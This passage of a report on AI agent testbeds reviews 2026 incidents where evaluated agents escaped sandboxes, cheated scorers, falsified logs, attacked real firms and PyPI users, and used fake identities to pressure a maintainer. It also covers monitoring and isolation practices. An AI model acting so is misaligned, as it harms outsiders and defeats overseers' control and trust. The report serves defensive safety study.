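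The terms of service from March 2026 make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. This is fair when an owner tells an agent to insult someone, but not when an agent misbehaves because of a post the site failed to filter or because someone stole the agent's key from the site's database. The terms also allow users as young as 13, and few 13-year-olds can judge what an agent on the family computer might give away.

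### What the owner owes, with an example

On an open platform, only an agent's owner can decide what the agent can access. Suppose a woman has read about Moltbook and wants to see how her agent would behave there. She could run it on the laptop where it already manages her email and calendar, or she could set up an empty virtual machine for it.

If she connects the laptop, the agent will read strangers' posts on the same computer that holds her tax returns, saved passwords and messages from friends. One successful injection could expose all of these. So could a malicious skill, whose code would run directly without going through the model. She could also lose some privacy without any attack. When Tenable's researcher asked agents about their owners, several described hobbies and gave first names. If the laptop belongs to her employer, the decision is not hers alone. The Dutch data protection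 authority has warned organizations not to use experimental agents on systems that handle regulated data, according to TechRadar.

On the virtual machine, she installs a new agent without copying over the old one's memory files, which are full of facts about her. She gives it no email account or saved logins. It still needs its Moltbook key and, unless the language model runs on the machine itself, a key to pay for the model. She can create a separate model key with a $10 spending limit, so if somebody takes over the agent, she loses at most $10 and deletes the machine.

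The drawback is that the new agent has no job and no history with her, so it will have less to talk about, and a researcher would learn less from it about how working agents behave in public. Agents with real work make an open platform scientifically interesting, but they are also the ones that can hurt their owners. For someone who is merely curious, the virtual machine is clearly the better choice. She could also read the site in a browser without connecting any agent.

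Her virtual machine, like the one MJ Rathbun ran on, does much less to protect other people. Her agent could still spread a scam or repeat malicious instructions that another agent then follows. She should read what it posts and shut it down when she loses interest, instead of leaving it to post for months.

### What observers owe

A researcher who only reads the site exposes no one to a new attack, but the posts may contain private information, and a permanent archive makes even public posts easier to search and harder to take back. Brach and colleagues used software to replace names, contact details and credentials in their collection. They acknowledge removal requests within 24 hours and act on them within 30 days. They kept the account names, and they warn users of the data not to assume that it is anonymous. Most of the other collections they compare, including Riegler and Gautam's,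 contain the posts largely as the site displayed them.

Removing a password from a research copy does not protect its owner while the original post is still online. An observer who finds what looks like a working credential should therefore report it to the site or the company that issued it, without testing it. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz took a similar approach to the database, reporting it immediately and then deleting the data it had accessed. But Wiz also edited an existing post to prove that outsiders could change posts, and the fix locked it out before it could restore the text. Researchers who need such proof should edit a post they created themselves.

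Posting test material is a field experiment even if every account on the site belongs to an agent, because the agents' owners pay for the model's replies and their computers carry out any instruction the agents follow. Tenable's questions about favorite colors were harmless, but Zenity Labs ran several accounts, had them upvote one another's posts, and published a world map showing the internet addresses of agents that followed its link. An internet address can reveal roughly where someone lives, and the company needed each one only for a moment to count agents by country.

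Before its live test, Zenity Labs copied Moltbook's feed to its own server, inserted draft posts and watched how its own test agents reacted. This was enough to show, without involving anyone else, that a well-written post could get an agent to open a link. The live test showed how widely this worked, which was useful because people were still arguing about whether the site had millions of active agents. Zenity Labs concluded that it had hundreds, but could have missed many because its posts disappeared from view within minutes.

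For most questions like this, researchers could ask owners first. Moltbook displayed the owners' X accounts on the agents' profiles, so they were much easier to contact than a stranger whose email address an agent has guessed. Volunteers could also have said which model and settings they used, which Zenity Labs had no way to find out. Volunteers might have been more careful than other owners, so the results would probably have understated the danger.

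Test posts also end up in other researchers' data. One of Zenity Labs' posts received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from its own accounts, and other agents republished versions of its text. A researcher who downloads the site later could easily mistake this for a movement among agents. Anyone who posts test material should publish a list of their accounts and posts afterwards, so that others can exclude them.

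## Case reports of tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents in a hacking test had attacked real people or organizations. Unlike Moltbook's founder, who wanted outsiders to connect their agents, the operators of these tests did not expect their agents to affect outsiders at all.

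Most of these tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a piece of secret text, called the flag. Companies run such tests before releasing a model to measure how much it could help a criminal. They usually switch off the misuse classifiers, which block dangerous requests in the released product, because these would also block the hacking they want to measure. The agent is then capable of hacking and has been told to do it, and the isolation around it is the main protection for outsiders.

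Agents at OpenAI broke through that isolation. At Anthropic, someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, and at AISI the testers had opened one on purpose. Much of the evidence comes from the operators' own reports, which are good sources on what happened but don't provide a sound basis for estimating how often it would happen again.

### Agents that broke out of OpenAI's test

OpenAI was running a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), its models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

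Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the attack grew out of an effort to cheat on the test.

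On July 8, an agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on an internal OpenAI service that other agents could reach. The agents were in separate sandboxes, and nobody had given them permission to communicate. Within a few hours, more than 50 of them had posted on the board, and they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks.

The agents could have submitted those flags and stopped. But after reading the research paper describing the test, they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats, so they spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate. Some agents volunteered as "sacrificial" and ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately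 false outputs, although those the investigators saw were easy to spot and looked like trials of the method.

About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had found credentials for the platform and later a way to make its servers return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using this method. In their written reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn more about the scorer, which the agents hoped would help them cheat on the test.

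Greenblatt reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators rarely saw agents that seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. One of the most severe cases they found was a malicious code contribution with a misleading description.

Separate sandboxes are supposed to keep one agent's failure from spreading to others. Once the agents had a shared board to write on, all of them could use what one discovered, and an agent that would never have found the way to Hugging Face could follow another's instructions. According to Scientific American, the company deleted the board, revoked credentials and rebuilt the system, but the agents created another board by a different method and resumed collaborating.

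The investigation leaves much of the operator's part in the incident unexplained. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit it to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, so it did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although OpenAI says that agents in training were already using unauthorized message boards in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13.

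### A connection Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into a real organization's systems.

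All six runs took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions described the environment to each model as a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. The instructions also did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. Such a list is unnecessary when an agent can reach only a few invented machines, but here it could reach the whole internet.

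Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage, in four runs of one challenge. Irregular had given its fictional target company almost the same name as a real one. When the model could not find the flag on the intended target, it came across the real company's website and attacked it. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

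Claude Mythos 5 harmed third parties. It found instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name and waited for the company to install it. Getting a PyPI account took most of the session. The model even looked for money to pay for a phone number, which should have been a strong hint that it was no longer in a hacking exercise.

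The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new software for threats. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

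The last of the three models was an unreleased internal research model from Anthropic. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, concluded that the neighboring machines belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's systems. When it recognized that the company was real, it declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

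Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued, Mythos 5 suspected its target was real but then decided it was not, and the research model eventually stopped. In July, Anthropic said this might be a sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned against concluding much from three cases.

That warning was justified. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, for which it had restarted the research model many times from the point where it had originally stopped. In only 5.5% of these replays did the model back off within ten actions. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped after *n* stretches would be:

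1 − 0.945ⁿ

This probability passes one half at the thirteenth stretch, after 130 actions, which is about a tenth of the length of the original run. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has just produced reasons to continue may continue again for the same reasons, possibly indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the test, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up its software incorrectly. The model tried seven more times, then attacked an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

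An operator could have prevented much of this by giving the model an explicit option to abandon an impossible task without penalty. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with that option, the model took it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic offered the option after the model had considered whether the internet was real, the model took it within ten turns in 40% of replays. The option was much less effective in that case, so it does not replace isolation.

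Mistakes in setting up tests may be common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a check of the company's recent internal tests found various faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. According to Scientific American, Meta reported a similar mistake that let one of its models get online during a test, where it exploited a flaw at another company.

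### A connection AISI opened on purpose

Britain's AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It ran the same challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Like the companies, it switched off the misuse classifiers.

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

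In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

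The agent also sent other people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The agent also tried to plant prompt injections for automated AI systems to read.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes ended up working together, this time through a public website. Shutting down every virtual machine would have left the material online, available to other agents and the public, so AISI needed GitHub's help to remove it.

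AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which is probably right if harm means stolen data or damaged software. But the maintainer had to examine hostile code and deal with a group of strangers who turned out to be one program. Like Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer had never agreed to test an AI agent. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier as a backup.

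AISI lists several contributing factors. The agents were persistent and tried routes that nobody had intended. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Difficulty does not fully explain the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Internet access was open, and general security monitoring caught the problem, not a system for watching the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agents to leave people alone or not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

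AISI also admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. According to the same report, it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The open connection is therefore hard to defend under the condition that no less exposed method will do, since an agent that has to download tools doesn't need to be able to write to a volunteer.

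### Three counts that are not rates

The figures from these investigations invite comparison, but they measure different things.

| Investigation | What the investigators counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, on OpenAI's test | About 700 agents that joined the attack | About 1,200 agents that used the message board |
| Anthropic, July review | 6 runs that broke into real organizations | 141,006 runs in which internet access was possible |
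| UK AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 122 runs of one challenge |

Dividing the numbers gives 58%, 0.004% and 8%. These percentages do not show that OpenAI's agents were thousands of times more dangerous than Anthropic's.

All 1,200 agents had already broken the rules of the test by using an unsanctioned message board, so the 58% that joined the attack is not an estimate of how many agents would join if they started with a normal task. The agents also influenced one another. If one had not posted the method for getting at Hugging Face's files, hundreds of others might never have tried, so the 700 cases are closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones.

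Anthropic's total has the opposite problem, because most of its hacking tests have no internet connection and a model behind a working barrier cannot attack an outsider. Dividing only by the runs in which the connection was open would give a higher rate. The July review had also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. That total includes many records unrelated to hacking tests, so it shows how widely Anthropic searched but is little help in estimating how likely a model is to attack an outsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* nevertheless calls it the number to take away.

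Anthropic and AISI also defined incidents differently. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts, such as the code the maintainer refused. Anthropic might have found more cases with AISI's definition.

AISI's figures are the closest to a rate of misbehavior, because it ran one challenge many times with known access. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so runs are a better measure than actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, about 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44. The difference is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to misbehave on this task. But the runs were not independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left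 behind. The percentages could also be very different for a challenge with a correct prompt.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

All these agents had instructions to hack something. On October 9, Anthropic published evidence that agents doing ordinary work also sometimes interfere with outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds, in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access code, or got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

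The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its task was to make up example tasks for random web pages and then carry them out. On July 18 it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

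The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had reached investigators, they might have spent hours on a witness who did not exist, or raised a family's hopes.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms in general. A longer list would probably have had other gaps, because nobody can foresee what a model will find on a randomly selected page. A person asked to try out a website would know without a rule not to invent evidence in a murder case. The testers could have used saved copies of the pages, where a submitted form goes nowhere.

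Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This fits the case of the data behind a fee better than the police tip, where nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5 and it could have chosen a harmless task. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, which is fair given their minimal impact. But the October cases involved filling in forms and collecting data from websites, which are much closer than break-ins to what people ask agents to do every day.

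Some of Anthropic's simulated tests support the same conclusion. The company gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Whether the tests or the models failed

In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself does not act as intended, for instance by disregarding the limits of its task.

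Anthropic had a reasonable argument. It had told the models to attack a target and told them they had no internet access. Designers of cyber ranges try to make their invented companies look real, so a convincing website does not prove that a model has left the range. The models also kept to the task of finding the flag and did not pursue goals of their own.

By September, Anthropic had come to think that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the incidents also revealed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

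The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from other computers during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that a system was real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize these signs, but during the task it usually explained them away or ignored them.

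Anthropic then edited the last material the model had seen and restarted it from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. When the edited material contained more signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, with or without the extra signs. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that the model attacked because it thought its target was not real.

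Mythos 5 did respond to explicit statements. When the output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs earlier instructions. If so, a rule given at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

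In these replays, the model starts with a long record of its own bad behavior, which may encourage more. Anthropic used AI graders for much of the scoring and could not check every result by hand. It also examined the model's internals for signs of unstated doubt about what the model was writing, but considers those results inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic paused its run and questioned it, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorization. But when Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. In the unedited replays, it interacted with the company's systems 69% of the time. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions were read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was reckless not to ask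 for permission, but a clear instruction from the operator would probably have prevented the attack.

To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that no one could solve within its limits. An AI auditor played the outside world and looked for ways to provoke misbehavior. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The figure was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

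This is a big improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. In the same test, Opus 4.7 took such an action in 22% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 21%, although Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company four times. Anthropic does not trust the test to rank models precisely. It does not know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear limits, and it thinks the auditor's efforts probably pushed the rates up.

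The models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that some or all of the situation was fake, and in the replication they were right. Anthropic therefore cannot tell how much of the 31% or 33% would remain if real people were involved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in their follow-up studies because of better training or because the models were aware of being in a test.

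AISI's researchers are less willing to excuse a model's behavior because it believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, at least when the model has poor reasons for thinking so. A model that excuses harm whenever it suspects it is in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes the real world for one, and Mythos 5 made that mistake for hours.

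Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. The assessment did not cover the AISI runs, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it, so the more reassuring findings may not describe how the model behaves in general.

Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 is part of the explanation. Anthropic made two versions and trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. It released the other because it worried that this training made the model lazy and because employees found the other version much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

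Training may have mattered at OpenAI too. When Anthropic staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight production models carried it out, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's agents, which were different models in a much more complicated situation.

A faulty connection explains how Anthropic's agents could reach a stranger's database, while biased reasoning and recklessness help explain what they did there. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But faulty setup accounts for less of what happened at AISI, where the connection worked as intended, or at OpenAI, where the agents found their own way out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together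 quite different failures, which had a lack of monitoring in common.

Responsibility still rests with the operator, not the model. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that alignment failures contributed, but insists that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Before a test begins, an operator can check the connection, the instructions and the exit, but not whether the model will behave well, because a new model's behavior is one of the things being tested.

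## Isolation, access limits and monitoring

Anthropic and the UK AISI both changed how they run tests after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced misuse classifiers to commit to a set of practices, which it now follows itself. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. AISI concludes that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and should limit in advance how far it can get.

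Both organizations had hacking tests in mind. These tests reward an agent for getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them thousands of times. But most of the measures would also suit a testbed where agents trade or talk.

### Why rare failures add up

Suppose each run of a test has a probability *p* of ending in an incident, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is:

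1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's July count of 6 runs in 141,006 gives a *p* of about 0.004%. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident would be about 35% in 10,000 runs and would exceed 50% after roughly 16,300. AISI's count of 10 runs in 122 gives a *p* of about 8%. The chance would then be about 82% in 20 runs and would exceed 50% on the ninth run.

These values of *p* are illustrations, not estimates for any future test, and the real runs were not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, as The Next Web points out, and some of AISI's agents used what earlier ones had left behind. In the extreme case, where one hidden fault decides the outcome of all 20 runs, the chance that anything goes wrong stays at 8%, but a failure would affect every run. An operator's real risk depends heavily on whether such a fault exists, which an average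 over many tests does not reveal.

The formula also shows how little an operator can prove by testing a model's behavior. To keep the chance of an incident in 10,000 runs below 1%, *p* must be under about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without an incident, and the operator would have to repeat the test for each new model.

Several barriers can protect much better than one. If two independent barriers each fail in 1% of runs, both fail in only 0.01%. However, barriers often fail for the same reason. At Anthropic, a single misunderstanding left the internet connection open and also led to a false statement about it in the prompt. Someone with the same misunderstanding might have designed a monitor that did not look for internet traffic at all.

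### Closing the connection and checking it

Anthropic wants hacking tests to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the service that runs the model. An agent in such a sandbox cannot pressure a volunteer or break into a company unless it finds a flaw in the sandbox. AISI used to allow internet access by default for this kind of test, but will now require its staff to justify it each time. Cutting off internet access does not protect people inside the testbed, whose files an agent can still delete.

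Anthropic also wants the keys to the model's service kept outside the sandbox. For example, a small relay program on another machine can hold the key and add it to each request. If someone then tricks the agent into publishing every file it can find, the key will not be among them. The agent can still run up a large bill by sending requests through the relay, so the operator needs a spending limit too.

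Someone should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. A simple way is to run a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses, and to start the test only if every attempt fails. This check would probably have caught the open connection behind Anthropic's incidents, but it does not find subtler gaps.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a gap that a simple check could easily have missed. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it tried to query outside search engines directly. Those requests failed, but the agent then found a hole in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

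Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for ways to escape its test environment before the real runs begin. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the exercise closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, because asking a capable model to escape is itself risky. The search should be long, because a test that runs thousands of times gives its agents thousands of chances to find a flaw that an hour's search missed.

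### Solvable tasks and clear instructions

An agent that can't succeed within the rules has a reason to look beyond them. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that a task is solvable by the intended route. AISI's check is better, because an agent may also look beyond the rules when a challenge can be solved only in a way its designers never thought of.

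Faulty tasks are common even at a company with many engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, configuration errors and opportunities to cheat.

A task can also become impossible during a run, as it did for the Anthropic model whose target shut down after 24 hours. The operator could use software to check the target every few minutes and pause the run if the target stops responding. Some research needs tasks that nobody knows how to solve, such as searching for undiscovered security flaws. In those cases, the agent should at least be able to give up without penalty. AISI found that an agent can behave badly even when its task is solvable.

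The prompt should also state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Anthropic wants evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, an agent that finds a working connection breaks no stated rule by using it, and may take the contradiction as a sign that everything around it is fake. An instruction still applies if the operator is wrong about the network.

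Writing down the scope takes almost no effort, but an operator can't depend on the agent to follow it. In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, a reminder to stay in scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Repeating the scope throughout a long run might help, but the agent could still ignore it, so something outside the agent has to enforce the most important limits.

### Accounts and limits

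Agents should have as few accounts as possible, and their access should expire quickly. According to OpenAI, during AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token (a code that works like a password) that another lab's agent had left in public. A token that expired after an hour would have been much less useful. But short-lived accounts don't stop an agent from opening new ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol also registered with outside network services in the same run.

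Anthropic's practices for evaluators do not include limits on spending or messages, perhaps because a hacking test is not supposed to involve writing to anyone. A testbed with many agents needs both kinds of limit. Agents in earlier experiments made 2.4 million requests to a queue and filled a blogging site with comments, and a cap of a few hundred a day would have stopped them early without anyone having to judge their intentions. A cap also works well with human approval of messages, because it keeps the number that staff have to read manageable. It would not stop a single harmful message, such as the false emergency that Ash sent to its contacts.

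### Watching a run and ending it

Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout every run. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, and the evaluator has to give it the scope. If an agent goes out of scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, a classifier blocks an attempt to escape before the agent's software carries it out.

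AISI's experience shows why monitoring has to happen live. On July 28 its staff ended every run and isolated the machines involved within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents' misconduct had begun on July 25. Anthropic took much longer to notice its own incidents. The earliest one it reported in July dated from April, according to Anthropic, but its staff didn't start reviewing old transcripts until July 23. They found suspicious ones that day, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests.

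Operators also need a rule for what to do after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI investigated early signs of trouble and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorized message board and others getting online without permission. OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the operator decides beforehand that any unexplained outside connection ends the run, the person on duty doesn't have to judge whether a vague worry justifies stopping an expensive experiment.

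OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced models in internal use and training, and did not cover every workload that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's new system covers more of these workloads. It examines a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. This may catch an agent whose written reasoning shows no sign of a problem, but few university groups could build such a system, and operators who rent a model from a company usually cannot see its internal activity.

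To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. It failed to get into those employees' machines. But its search resembles the way Anthropic's research model went looking for its missing target, so a miss of this kind could be more serious in a test with an open connection. Other operators can use the replay method to test whether their monitors catch known failures.

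People can also undermine a monitor. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. During training, a model may also learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the bad behavior. Anthropic modified its classifier for training to reduce this risk.

Finally, the operator needs a way to shut down the whole testbed from a computer the agents can't reach. The shutdown should stop every agent, cancel scheduled jobs and revoke accounts and keys. Staff should rehearse it while agents are running, since they may otherwise discover during an emergency that the only person with the password is unavailable. A shutdown can't take back emails the agents have sent or remove code they have put on someone else's site.

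### Substitutes for the live internet

These restrictions make a test less realistic. The Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, points out that advanced models need practice in finding information and operating websites, and that removing such tasks entirely would leave their training disconnected from their later work. Operators can preserve some realism with allowlists, stored copies of web pages or simulated services.

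An allowlist lets agents reach a few named sites and blocks the rest. This suits an agent that needs current data or software from a known source. But many useful sites also accept contributions. GitHub and PyPI, which Mythos 5 misused in the summer incidents, would be on almost any programmer's allowlist. The operator could allow downloads but block logins and uploads, or have staff download the necessary software before the test.

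A stored copy lets agents search and read real pages without contacting the sites. Another team can also repeat the experiment with the same pages. However, stored pages go out of date, and they can't show how a site would have responded to an agent.

A poor copy may even lead an agent to look for a way out of its environment. In OpenAI's September incident, the agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, and it tried to reach other search engines only after its search tool returned irrelevant results. It also guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, and downloaded the test's questions and scoring program from the stored copy. An operator should therefore check that the copy contains what the agents need for the task but not the answers.

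Simulated services, such as a bank or a code-sharing site that exists only inside the testbed, let agents change data as well as read it. Researchers can then study fraud or harassment without a real victim. But somebody has to decide how the bank treats a suspicious transfer, and the results will partly reflect that decision. The results will also partly reflect how simulated people behave. A language model playing a volunteer programmer may be more patient with a pushy stranger than a real programmer would be, or easier to fool.

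### OpenAI and Anthropic cut off the live web

The September incident led OpenAI to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS reports that OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls and that it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalized the behavior. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the pause lasted 11 days, until October 1.

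OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the company's new arrangements. Its most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web, and will do so until the company has better safeguards. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, which is a good reason to restrict them more tightly than released ones.

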